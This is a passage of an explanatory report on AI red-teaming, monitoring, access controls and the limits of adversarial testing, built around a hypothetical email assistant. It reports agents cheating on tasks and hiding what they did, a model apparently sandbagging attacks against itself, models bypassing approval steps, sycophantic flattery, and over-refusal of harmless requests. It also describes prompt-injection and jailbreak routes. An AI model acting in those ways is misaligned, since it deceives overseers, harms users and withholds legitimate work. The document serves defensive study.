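The target's session gave better explanations because it still contained the instructions, tool results and reasoning that had led to the failure. Removing the reasoning made later attacks succeed 6 to 17 percentage points less often. But the target was bad at writing the next attack against itself. When it tried, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%.

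Refusals are at least visible in the records, but a model can also comply and write weaker attacks. With one arrangement of GPT-5.1, the model refused in only 3.6% of tasks, yet the success rate for directly typed attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging (performing below one's ability) but don't claim to know the cause. A developer who asks a model to attack itself could therefore get a clean result because the attacks were weak, and should first check that the same loop can break a version with a known weakness.

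### Where automation gains coverage, and what it misses

The loop's main advantage is the number of combinations it can try. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that can put a prompt into different encodings, run known multi-turn strategies and score the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it lets them examine far more possible failures than manual testing would. It also lets them repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work.

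An unconstrained search, though, may find one successful trick and produce many versions of it. Wei and colleagues reward their software for attacks that differ from each other and for finding failures in each of six categories, including data theft and tool misuse. They report full coverage, but they count a category as covered once one attack in it scores above a threshold, so the software could reach full coverage by finding six failures while missing hundreds of others.

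Automated red-teaming also tends to find only the harms its judge can recognise. Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia explain that when developers train an attacking model, it earns a reward each time the judge counts a response as harmful, so it learns to produce more attacks of that kind. If profanity is the easiest harm to trigger, the attacker may end up eliciting only profanity, even though the judge could detect other harms. Many judges were also trained on datasets of offensive or criminal content with few examples of an agent leaking data.

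The Nvidia researchers' solution is to state each goal in ordinary language and have a large model write a scoring guide for each one. They used these guides to train a small attacking model, Qwen3-8B, and then tested it on goals it had not seen in training. Other software that was not used in the training judged the results. The trained attacker was more effective than the original model, which suggests that developers can direct such a tool at a new kind of failure without retraining it.

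A person still had to name the new goals. If nobody has thought of an assistant imitating the user's voice, nobody will write a scoring guide for it. The loop also tests only the environment its developers have simulated, so a test mailbox would miss an attacker who phones the help desk to get the approval step switched off.

Attack software can also learn to fool the judge instead of the target if it gets credit for doing so. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Checking 50,000 successes this way may be impractical, but a random sample of 200 would show whether a large share are false.

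### What only standard repetition can show

Some failures can be detected only by measuring how often something happens across many outputs. Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender. One picture of a male boss would not have shown bias, so the testers generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand. Although this was a red-team operation, it was useful because the testers ran each prompt many times.

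Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from December 2026, applies the same idea to cheating by agents. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and the testers ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

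| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*Six of the 20 models, including the lowest and highest rates.*

A red team could easily have missed the size of this difference. Suppose testers gave each agent up to 100 tasks like these and stopped at the first cheat. If the runs were independent, they would have about a 98% chance of catching Claude Opus 5.5 cheating and would be practically certain to catch Gemini 3.8 Flash. They would then report that both agents can cheat, even though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats about 15 times as often.

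The tracker is less helpful for choosing between closely ranked models. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may or may not cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon. A good score for cheating also doesn't predict a good score for something else. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were well behind the leaders on cheating but among the strongest at resisting prompt injection. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, and pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in keeping them as customers, though it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

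Repeating a fixed test also shows whether a change has helped. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating. A severe warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when told not to, but there were only 23 runs for each model under each set of instructions, so some of these increases could be chance. A tester who tried the warning in a few conversations could not have measured the overall improvement.

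The same experiment shows how misleading a benchmark score alone can be. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. They passed the rest by cheating, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing at NIST, also found leaked solutions and tricks to fool the scoring software in its own agent benchmarks. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Anyone who relies on an agent benchmark should therefore have a person read at least a sample of the successful runs.

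Repeated standard tests work only for fairly common failures. A benchmark of 500 messages will almost certainly reveal that the email assistant gets dates wrong in 1 message in 50, but it will probably miss an invoice leak that happens in 1 message in 100,000.

### From a discovery to a fixed test

Developers often use all three methods in order. People discover a failure, software searches for variants of it, and a fixed test checks that it doesn't come back. If a tester finds that a calendar invitation can make the email assistant forward invoices, an automated attacker can try the same idea in other languages, in longer invitations and in attached files. The results show how much a repair has to cover. After the repair, the developer tests every new version with a few hundred of the successful attacks, along with some ordinary invitations to check that the assistant still accepts those.

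OpenAI did roughly this when it turned testers' findings about DALL-E 3 into an automated evaluation. Gray Swan does it on a larger scale by testing new models with attacks from its public contests. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks from such contests also work on other models. Old attacks are therefore a useful first check of a new model. But at least half of them fail on a model they were not written for, so a good result may only show that different attacks are needed to break the new model.

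It helps to keep some variants away from the people who make the repair. If they see all 300 attacks, they may fix the assistant for only those 300 and pass the test without removing the weakness. Microsoft's team repeats the whole sequence in what it calls break-fix cycles, with a new round of red-teaming after each round of repairs, and used this approach on the Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that repairs can introduce new risks, which a test based on the old failure would not detect.

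A developer doesn't need red-teaming to discover a failure it already knows about from a user's complaint, a published attack or another product with the same components. It can also skip red-teaming for a small change, such as a new greeting for an assistant, that adds no new ability, interface, data or group of users. Allowing the assistant to open attachments would call for red-teaming because it adds a new ability.

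Searching for variants is unnecessary when the repair blocks the whole attack route. If the assistant no longer reads calendar invitations, generating 5,000 of them is pointless. The outdated video component needed to be updated and isolated from the network, and finding a thousand other malicious files would not have changed that. Automated search is also a poor choice when no automated judge can recognise success, as with an unfamiliar laboratory procedure. Experts would then have to review every result, and their time is probably better spent on a few attacks of their own.

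A developer can drop the fixed test after removing the feature, or if a simpler check does the same job, such as software that reports outdated components. Skipping the test because nobody plans to change the system is safe only if the model also stays the same. Many companies rent their model from another firm, which may update it without asking them, and a ten-minute test is an easy way to notice.

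Sometimes an automated evaluation comes first and gives people a reason to investigate. If the assistant's score on ordinary scheduling requests jumps from 80% to 99% overnight, the developer should have someone read the records before treating the jump as good news. The assistant may have improved, or it may have found the answers to the test.

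## When are monitoring and access controls needed instead of red-teaming, or alongside it?

An organisation needs monitoring when failures depend on how real people use a system, or on attacks that nobody has invented yet. It needs access controls when a failure would be so harmful that a red-team test that finds no problems isn't reassuring enough. Red-teaming is still useful alongside both, to check whether the monitoring raises an alarm and whether attackers can get around the controls.

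A red team with two weeks to attack the email assistant might try a few thousand malicious emails. After release, monitoring can cover every message the assistant sends, including those caused by attacks invented after the red team finished. A rule that lets the assistant send invoices only to registered addresses would keep them from a stranger even if the red team and the monitoring both missed the attack.

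### What only real use revealed

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

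The automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users', and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for flattery, and none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test, and launched the model despite the testers' concerns.

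The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI could see from feedback and its own data that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

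Monitoring caught a problem within two days that the tests had missed. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many people had probably already used the flattering version. Monitoring can shorten a failure, but only after it has reached some users.

Red-teaming might not have helped. OpenAI used it for its most advanced models and for risky new product features, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. This update looked like a small change because it added no new tool or interface and involved no attacker. A red team asked to play users in distress might well have noticed the flattery, but someone would have had to think of asking for that. OpenAI also launched the update despite a warning from people who had talked with the model.

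The A/B test also involved real users, but it missed the problem because it measured whether they liked the answers. Monitoring can miss a problem for the same reason. If OpenAI had watched only the thumbs-up rate after launch, the update might have looked like a success.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery to its launch process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before everyone else got it.

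### Catching misuse, and what it costs in privacy

Monitoring can also reveal patterns that don't show up in any one conversation. Suppose a thief sends one email to each of 50 companies that use the email assistant, posing as a different supplier each time. Each email looks ordinary on its own, but someone who could see the logs of all 50 assistants might notice that the assistants had sent invoices to the same new address on the same afternoon.

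Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company began keeping data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5. The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange and then deletes it will miss the connection. The company had seen attempts ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyber attacks, some using login details stolen from business customers. Red-teaming before release can't find a stolen account, because the theft hasn't happened yet. After a theft, the account still looks legitimate, and only a change in how it is used might reveal the thief.

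In 2026, Anthropic published a report on malicious activity it had detected. The company said it had blocked every case it identified, used the experience to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with governments and other companies (Associated Press, 2026). This is good evidence that monitoring catches some misuse, but not of what share it catches, since a company that detected one case in ten could also block every case it identified. To estimate the share, a developer could have a red team misuse some accounts without warning the monitoring staff, and count how many they catch.

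Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose the assistant sends a million messages a day across all customers, and ten of those messages contain stolen invoices. A monitor that catches 90% of thefts and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages would raise about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine would be real. Either someone has to review the alerts, or the company has to let software block flagged messages automatically and accept that it will stop about 1,000 harmless ones a day.

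The people who review alerts may also see private information they shouldn't. An email assistant's logs, for example, could contain medical letters, legal advice and salary details. Many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model whose developer kept their data, so Anthropic lets them store it in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated software looks for signs of serious misuse and sends alerts to the customer, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to provide staff to review the alerts.

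This should work well when an outsider has stolen a customer's login details, because the customer has a strong reason to act. It seems weaker when the customer is misusing the model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tested a different arrangement, in which its software sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without revealing the prompts or responses behind it. The developer then learns that something may be wrong but has less information to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

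### Limiting the damage from attacks nobody has found

A developer can't find every prompt injection that works on the email assistant, because attackers can always write new ones. Suppose the developer finds 400 successful injections and trains the model on them until it resists 99% of new ones. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 200 different emails still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

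Requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Removing the assistant's permission to send goes further, since it can then only write drafts.

| | Finding injections and training against them | Requiring approval before sending | Removing the permission to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Attacks similar to those already found | Any unwanted message that the user notices | All sending by the assistant |
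| What can still go wrong | A new attack works | The user approves without reading, or a message skips the approval step | Data leaves by another route |
| Cost to the user | The model may refuse some harmless requests | Interruptions | The user has to send every draft |

Approval works only if software outside the model enforces it. If the rule is only in the assistant's instructions, a hidden instruction may cause the model to ignore it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that in testing, its new model could still sometimes bypass approvals and the automated checks that can replace them. A red team should therefore attack the approval step, for example by trying to get the assistant to send a message through a tool that doesn't require approval.

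A user who gets 60 approval requests a day will soon stop reading them. If the assistant asks only about new addresses, the user might get three a day and is more likely to read each one. But an attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox could then receive invoices without any approval, so the developer has to decide which risk is worse.

Removing a permission is usually better than further testing when few people use it and a single misuse would be serious. Suppose an assistant can permanently delete mail, but only 1% of users ever ask it to. An engineer could remove that permission in an afternoon, and no hidden instruction could then make the assistant destroy a company's records. Weeks of testing would still leave some doubt, because a small test can easily miss a rare failure. But if most customers bought the assistant to send replies, removing its permission to send would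 make it nearly useless. The developer would do better to keep the permission, require approval for emails to new addresses, and have a red team attack the result.

After removing a permission, the developer should still check for routes it has overlooked. An assistant that can't send mail may still leak data through calendar events, as Gemini did in Google DeepMind's tests. A red team is good at finding such routes, and the developer can then close each one without searching for every email that might exploit it.

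A less drastic option is to limit how much the assistant can do. If it can send at most five invoices a day to new addresses, and someone always investigates suspicious messages within two days, a thief can take only about ten invoices from each mailbox. In general, the most an attacker can take is the permitted rate multiplied by the time it takes to notice and respond. This limit applies to any attack that uses the sending tool, including attacks nobody has found. But an accountant with 80 invoices to send to new customers at the end of the month will have to send most of them by hand.

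### Giving some users more access than others

The same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A bank's security team and a thief might both ask a model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. A filter that reads only the request can't reliably tell them apart, so the developer may have to find out who is asking.

Anthropic does this with a model it released in two forms on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model for organisations that Anthropic has approved for work in those fields. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it. In most applications, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus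 5 the biology ones, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The safeguards also restrict legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters cautiously so that it could release the model quickly. The filters sometimes caught harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By August, the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

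With Fable 5.1, programmers using Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction came from Anthropic changing the rules to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't show how much better the filters had become at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

The average loss of performance seems small, but the safeguards affect some users much more than others. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The two forms of the previous version were further apart on a coding benchmark, scoring 55.8% and 60.9%. Most people will rarely notice the safeguards, but a virologist without approval may get answers from the weaker model for much of the working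 day.

Approving users takes time and leaves some deserving people out. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so security teams elsewhere had to wait. Approved access can also be misused by a dishonest employee or someone who steals an account. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention by default for Mythos as well as Fable, which lets it monitor approved users too.

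Restricting access can also give a developer time to build better safeguards. Anthropic at first considered existing safeguards insufficient for a Mythos-level model, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later it released Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Red-teaming could inform the decision to release, but the restriction reduced the risk while Anthropic was still working on safeguards.

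### What a developer loses by releasing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights, people can use the model without going through the developer's filters, monitoring or account checks. The developer also can't withdraw the model. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. If a published model had the same problem, its developer could release a better version, but anyone could keep using the old one.

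The safeguards trained into the model remain, but they may not do much. The Chinese company Moonshot has published the weights of its model Kimi K3. UK and US government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyber attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. People with the weights can also train the model further to weaken its refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking ability of open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

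Moonshot therefore tried to reduce the capabilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before anyone could download it. The company offered the model through its own apps in October 2026, with the weights due by 4 November. During development, it had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the training data and security tasks later in training. It removed both and kept the general programming material.

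To measure the effect, Moonshot tested two versions of its model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%.

The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model is still very good at hacking. Even after the cut, it is far better than Kimi K3, which scored only 33.3% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. Someone with the weights could also try to restore the lost skill by training the model on security material.

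Moonshot says it aimed only to avoid releasing a freely available model that extended what the best hacking models could already do, rather than to make the model harmless. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier considers this a serious argument but notes that the comparison with closed models relies on Moonshot's internal benchmark, which outsiders can't check.

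With open weights, an organisation such as a hospital could run the email assistant on its own computers. No outside company would hold its patients' letters, and the model would change only when the hospital chose. But the hospital would also become responsible for filters, monitoring and repairs. Red-teaming before release is more important than usual because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. If the testing reveals a danger that only filters or monitoring could contain, the safest response is to keep the weights private.

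### The arithmetic of layers

No safeguard is perfect, so developers often use several together. Suppose the email assistant has three safeguards against hidden instructions. A filter on incoming mail misses 10% of attacks, the model follows 10% of the hidden instructions it reads, and the user wrongly approves 20% of the resulting messages. Out of 10,000 attacks, 1,000 get past the filter, the model follows 100 of those, and the user approves 20. The overall success rate is 0.2%, even though each safeguard fails 10% or 20% of the time.

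This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so that an email that fools the filter is no more likely than any other to fool the model or the user. Real attacks may violate this assumption. For example, an attacker could pose as a regular supplier and send a polite message saying that its new accountant needs copies of the last ten invoices. The filter could pass the message, the model could accept the request, and the user could approve it, all because it looks like ordinary business.

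The table shows how much difference such attacks make. Each layer misses the same share of the 10,000 attacks in every row when tested alone.

| Attacks that use a trick that beats all three layers | Total attacks that succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 116 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 504 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

*The filter misses 10% of all attacks, the model 10% and the user 20%. The layers fail independently on attacks that don't use the trick.*

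If 5% of the attacks use the trick, about 25 times as many get through as you'd predict by multiplying the layers' miss rates. A developer who tested each layer separately would find miss rates of 10%, 10% and 20% in every row, and couldn't tell whether the whole system stopped 99.8% of attacks or only 90%. Even more attacks could get through after release, because attackers who learn of a trick that works will stop using the ones that don't.

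Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success, even when the layers are independent. If each email has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 1,000 different emails has about an 86% chance of at least one success. If monitoring blocks the attacker after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. This is a good reason to combine monitoring with the other layers, though an attacker who can keep changing addresses may get more than ten attempts.

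Developers can make shared failures less likely by choosing layers that depend on different things. A second filter trained on the same examples as the first would probably miss many of the same emails. A rule that invoices can go only to addresses the accounts department has registered doesn't depend on how convincing the email is, so an attacker would have to get a false address registered.

### Red-teaming the layers together

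A red team should therefore attack the system with every layer switched on and record which layers each attack gets past. It can then switch layers off to learn what each one contributes. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks on the email assistant, the filter misses 100 and, with the filter off, the model follows the instructions in 100. If these failures were independent, about ten attacks would get past both layers. If 40 do, the layers share a weakness, and the developer should read those 40 emails to find out what they have in common.

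Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 tested two filters together, one checking what users typed and the other checking what the model answered. Participants had to get past both and still obtain a useful answer, and some succeeded within days. Testing the filters separately could have measured how often each missed harmful text, but not how often a single attack would get past both filters.

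The safeguards on Fable 5 also got through testing before someone found a way around them. Anthropic's staff attacked the filters first, and outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours on them in a bug-bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Within about three weeks of the model's launch on 9 June 2026, a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, customers had lost access, and Anthropic had restored the model with a new filter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the new filter blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases.

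The 99% applies only to a known attack. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguards itself and commissioned tests from two outside organisations, along with automated attacks by Gray Swan. It reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. But it said the same about Fable 5, so it apparently didn't consider the jailbreak that led to the export controls critical. To rely on such a result, readers need to know how serious a jailbreak must be to count as critical.

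Testers also need to check what happens after a safeguard catches something. When Fable's safeguards flag a question, another model may answer it, so a test that stops at the flag would miss a harmful answer from that model. For the email assistant, a message that the filter quarantines is still a risk if the user can release it with one click.

Red-teaming can continue after release to test the monitoring. The developer could have testers steal invoices from a few dummy mailboxes on the live service, without telling the people who handle alerts. If the alert comes after ten minutes but nobody reads it until Monday, the developer needs more staff or an automatic block, and a better filter for hidden instructions wouldn't fix that.

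## What can adversarial testing not show about reliability and harm to people?

Adversarial testing can't show how often a system makes mistakes in ordinary use, or how much it changes what people can do. Such testing also misses harms that appear only across many people or over a long time. To learn about these, an organisation has to study ordinary tasks and real users.

### Why attacks are a poor sample of ordinary use

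Attackers look for something that works and then do more of it, so their inputs rarely resemble what most users send. Suppose the email assistant handles 10,000 scheduling requests of three kinds:

| Request | Number | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meeting in one time zone | 9,000 | 0.2% | 18 |
| A meeting across several time zones | 800 | 3% | 24 |
| A change to a repeating meeting | 200 | 20% | 40 |

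A red team trying to make the assistant get dates wrong would soon find that it makes errors when changing repeating meetings, and could truthfully report a success rate of 20%. The error rate across all requests is only 0.82%. The finding is still valuable, because changes to repeating meetings cause almost half of the errors. But the developer can't work out that share without knowing how often users make each kind of request.

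Measuring reliability therefore requires running repeated trials on tasks in roughly the proportions that users bring them, counting the errors, and reporting a margin of uncertainty. If the assistant gets two dates wrong in 500 requests, its observed error rate is 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%.

### Right once or right every time?

A user who relies on the assistant without checking its work needs it to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency in 18 models. The Google researchers wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least three out of four people answered the original version correctly.

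The final test has 544 questions in families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the 16-answer measure. The gap was much wider for some other models:

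| Model | Correct on one try | Correct all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

*Four of the 18 models. The first two are among the best five.*

If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every answer, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right every time, so asking it the same question again would rarely expose a mistake. Other models were less predictable. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

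Small changes to a question also affected whether a model failed. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one of them. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. A developer who tests the assistant with a single wording of each request could easily miss such a failure.

Claude Opus 5.5 also refused to answer the test's harmless questions 1.6% of the time, which lowered its 16-answer score from 67.4% to 63.0%. A red team looking for harmful answers would have had no reason to record those refusals.

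The researchers selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the test is harder than everyday use and the 86% does not estimate how often models satisfy their users. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, which matters much more for an assistant that reads photographed receipts than for one that reads only text. The questions also required no tools and only one reply. Kelly and colleagues cite work by Rabanser and others, who found that agents' consistency had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

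The consistency a developer needs depends on the use. If the email assistant handles 98% of requests correctly and a user makes 20 requests a week, the user has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one error that week, assuming the errors are independent. At 99.9%, the chance is about 2%. An assistant with 98% accuracy may still be useful to someone who reads every message before sending it.

### A dangerous answer and a more capable person

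When a red team gets a model to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure, it shows that the model can give a dangerous answer, but not that anyone can do more with the model than without it. The same explanation may be in a textbook, or the reader may lack the skill to follow it. Researchers call an increase in what people can do with a model "uplift", and measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

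*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and had eight weeks to work on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the procedures, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

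The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though chance could explain that gap too. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

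So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest effect therefore fits the data better than a large one.

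These results apply to models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Current models are far more capable, so the trial is weak evidence about how much today's models would help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain.

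Expert red-teaming answers a different question from a trial like this:

| | Expert red-teaming | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can someone get accurate and dangerous help from the model? | Do people with the model achieve more than people without it? |
| Who uses the model | Experts who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer | The people whose abilities are the concern, such as novices |
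| What it may miss | Whether the help makes a practical difference | What a more skilled or determined person could do |

The two methods can disagree in either direction. A model might give an expert an alarming answer that no novice could use. Another model might refuse every dangerous request but still help a novice with ordinary advice, such as how to avoid contaminating cells. A red team that looks only for forbidden answers would miss this.

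A trial is also slow. Participants in this one had 39 sessions of four hours each, and the results came out six months after the last session. A developer deciding whether to release a new model next month can't wait that long, so it will probably have to rely on expert judgement. Trials can then show whether the experts tend to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

### Harms that no single answer reveals

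Some harms involve no obviously bad answer for a red team to find. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term effects of using it, such as changes in people's behaviour or in the workforce. It proposes red-teaming to identify failures and field testing to find out how common they are in regular use. It is a position paper that argues for measuring these effects and provides no measurements of them.

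Unequal treatment is one example. Suppose a company uses the email assistant to answer job applications, and the assistant invites 40% of applicants with one kind of name to an interview but only 37% of similar applicants with another. Each rejection might be polite and defensible. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need about 4,100 applications with each kind of name. A red team could suggest which names to compare, but a few dozen replies would be too few to detect the difference reliably.

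Dependence takes time to develop. Someone who lets the assistant write every difficult email for a year may find it harder to write one alone, even if every email was good. A company could test this by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its new staff, then asking all the new staff to write emails without it a year later. Asking users whether they like the assistant wouldn't be enough, since users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test.

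Even the users may not see effects on institutions. If the assistant makes it easy to write formal complaints, a town council that used to get 100 a month might get 2,000. Each complaint could be accurate and reasonable, yet the staff might no longer reach the urgent ones in time. To find out about the delays, the developer would have to ask the council.

### Who decides what to test?

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, published by the research institute Data & Society in October 2023, argues that red-teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw. A model that reveals a hidden credit card number has clearly failed, but testers looking for "unfairness" may disagree about every result.

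The public exercise at DEF CON in 2023 could not uncover kinds of harm that nobody had anticipated, because the organisers had fixed its 21 challenges in advance. Judges accepted about half of the participants' submissions as real vulnerabilities. Some participants doubted that the exercise counted as red-teaming at all.

Friedler and colleagues recommend combining red-teaming with outside audits, public consultation and impact assessments, which examine whom a system could affect and how. They worry that a company or government might treat red-teaming as a substitute for these. They don't give an example of that happening, so their critique doesn't show how common it is. The substitution would be tempting because a two-day event costs less than months of consultation and is unlikely to lead to a demand to abandon the product.

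Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, develop this argument from 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They found that the public usually gets to test systems that companies have already built, and has little chance to influence systems still in development. For example, staff invited to attack the email assistant may find ways to make it leak mail, but they can't use the exercise to decide whether it should read their mail at all.

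### What a wider range of testers can find

Supporters of public red-teaming reply that outsiders can reveal harms that developers have overlooked. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that in-house teams often lack diversity and favour the developer's categories of harm. Some of these researchers work for Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public exercises, so they have an interest in the method's success.

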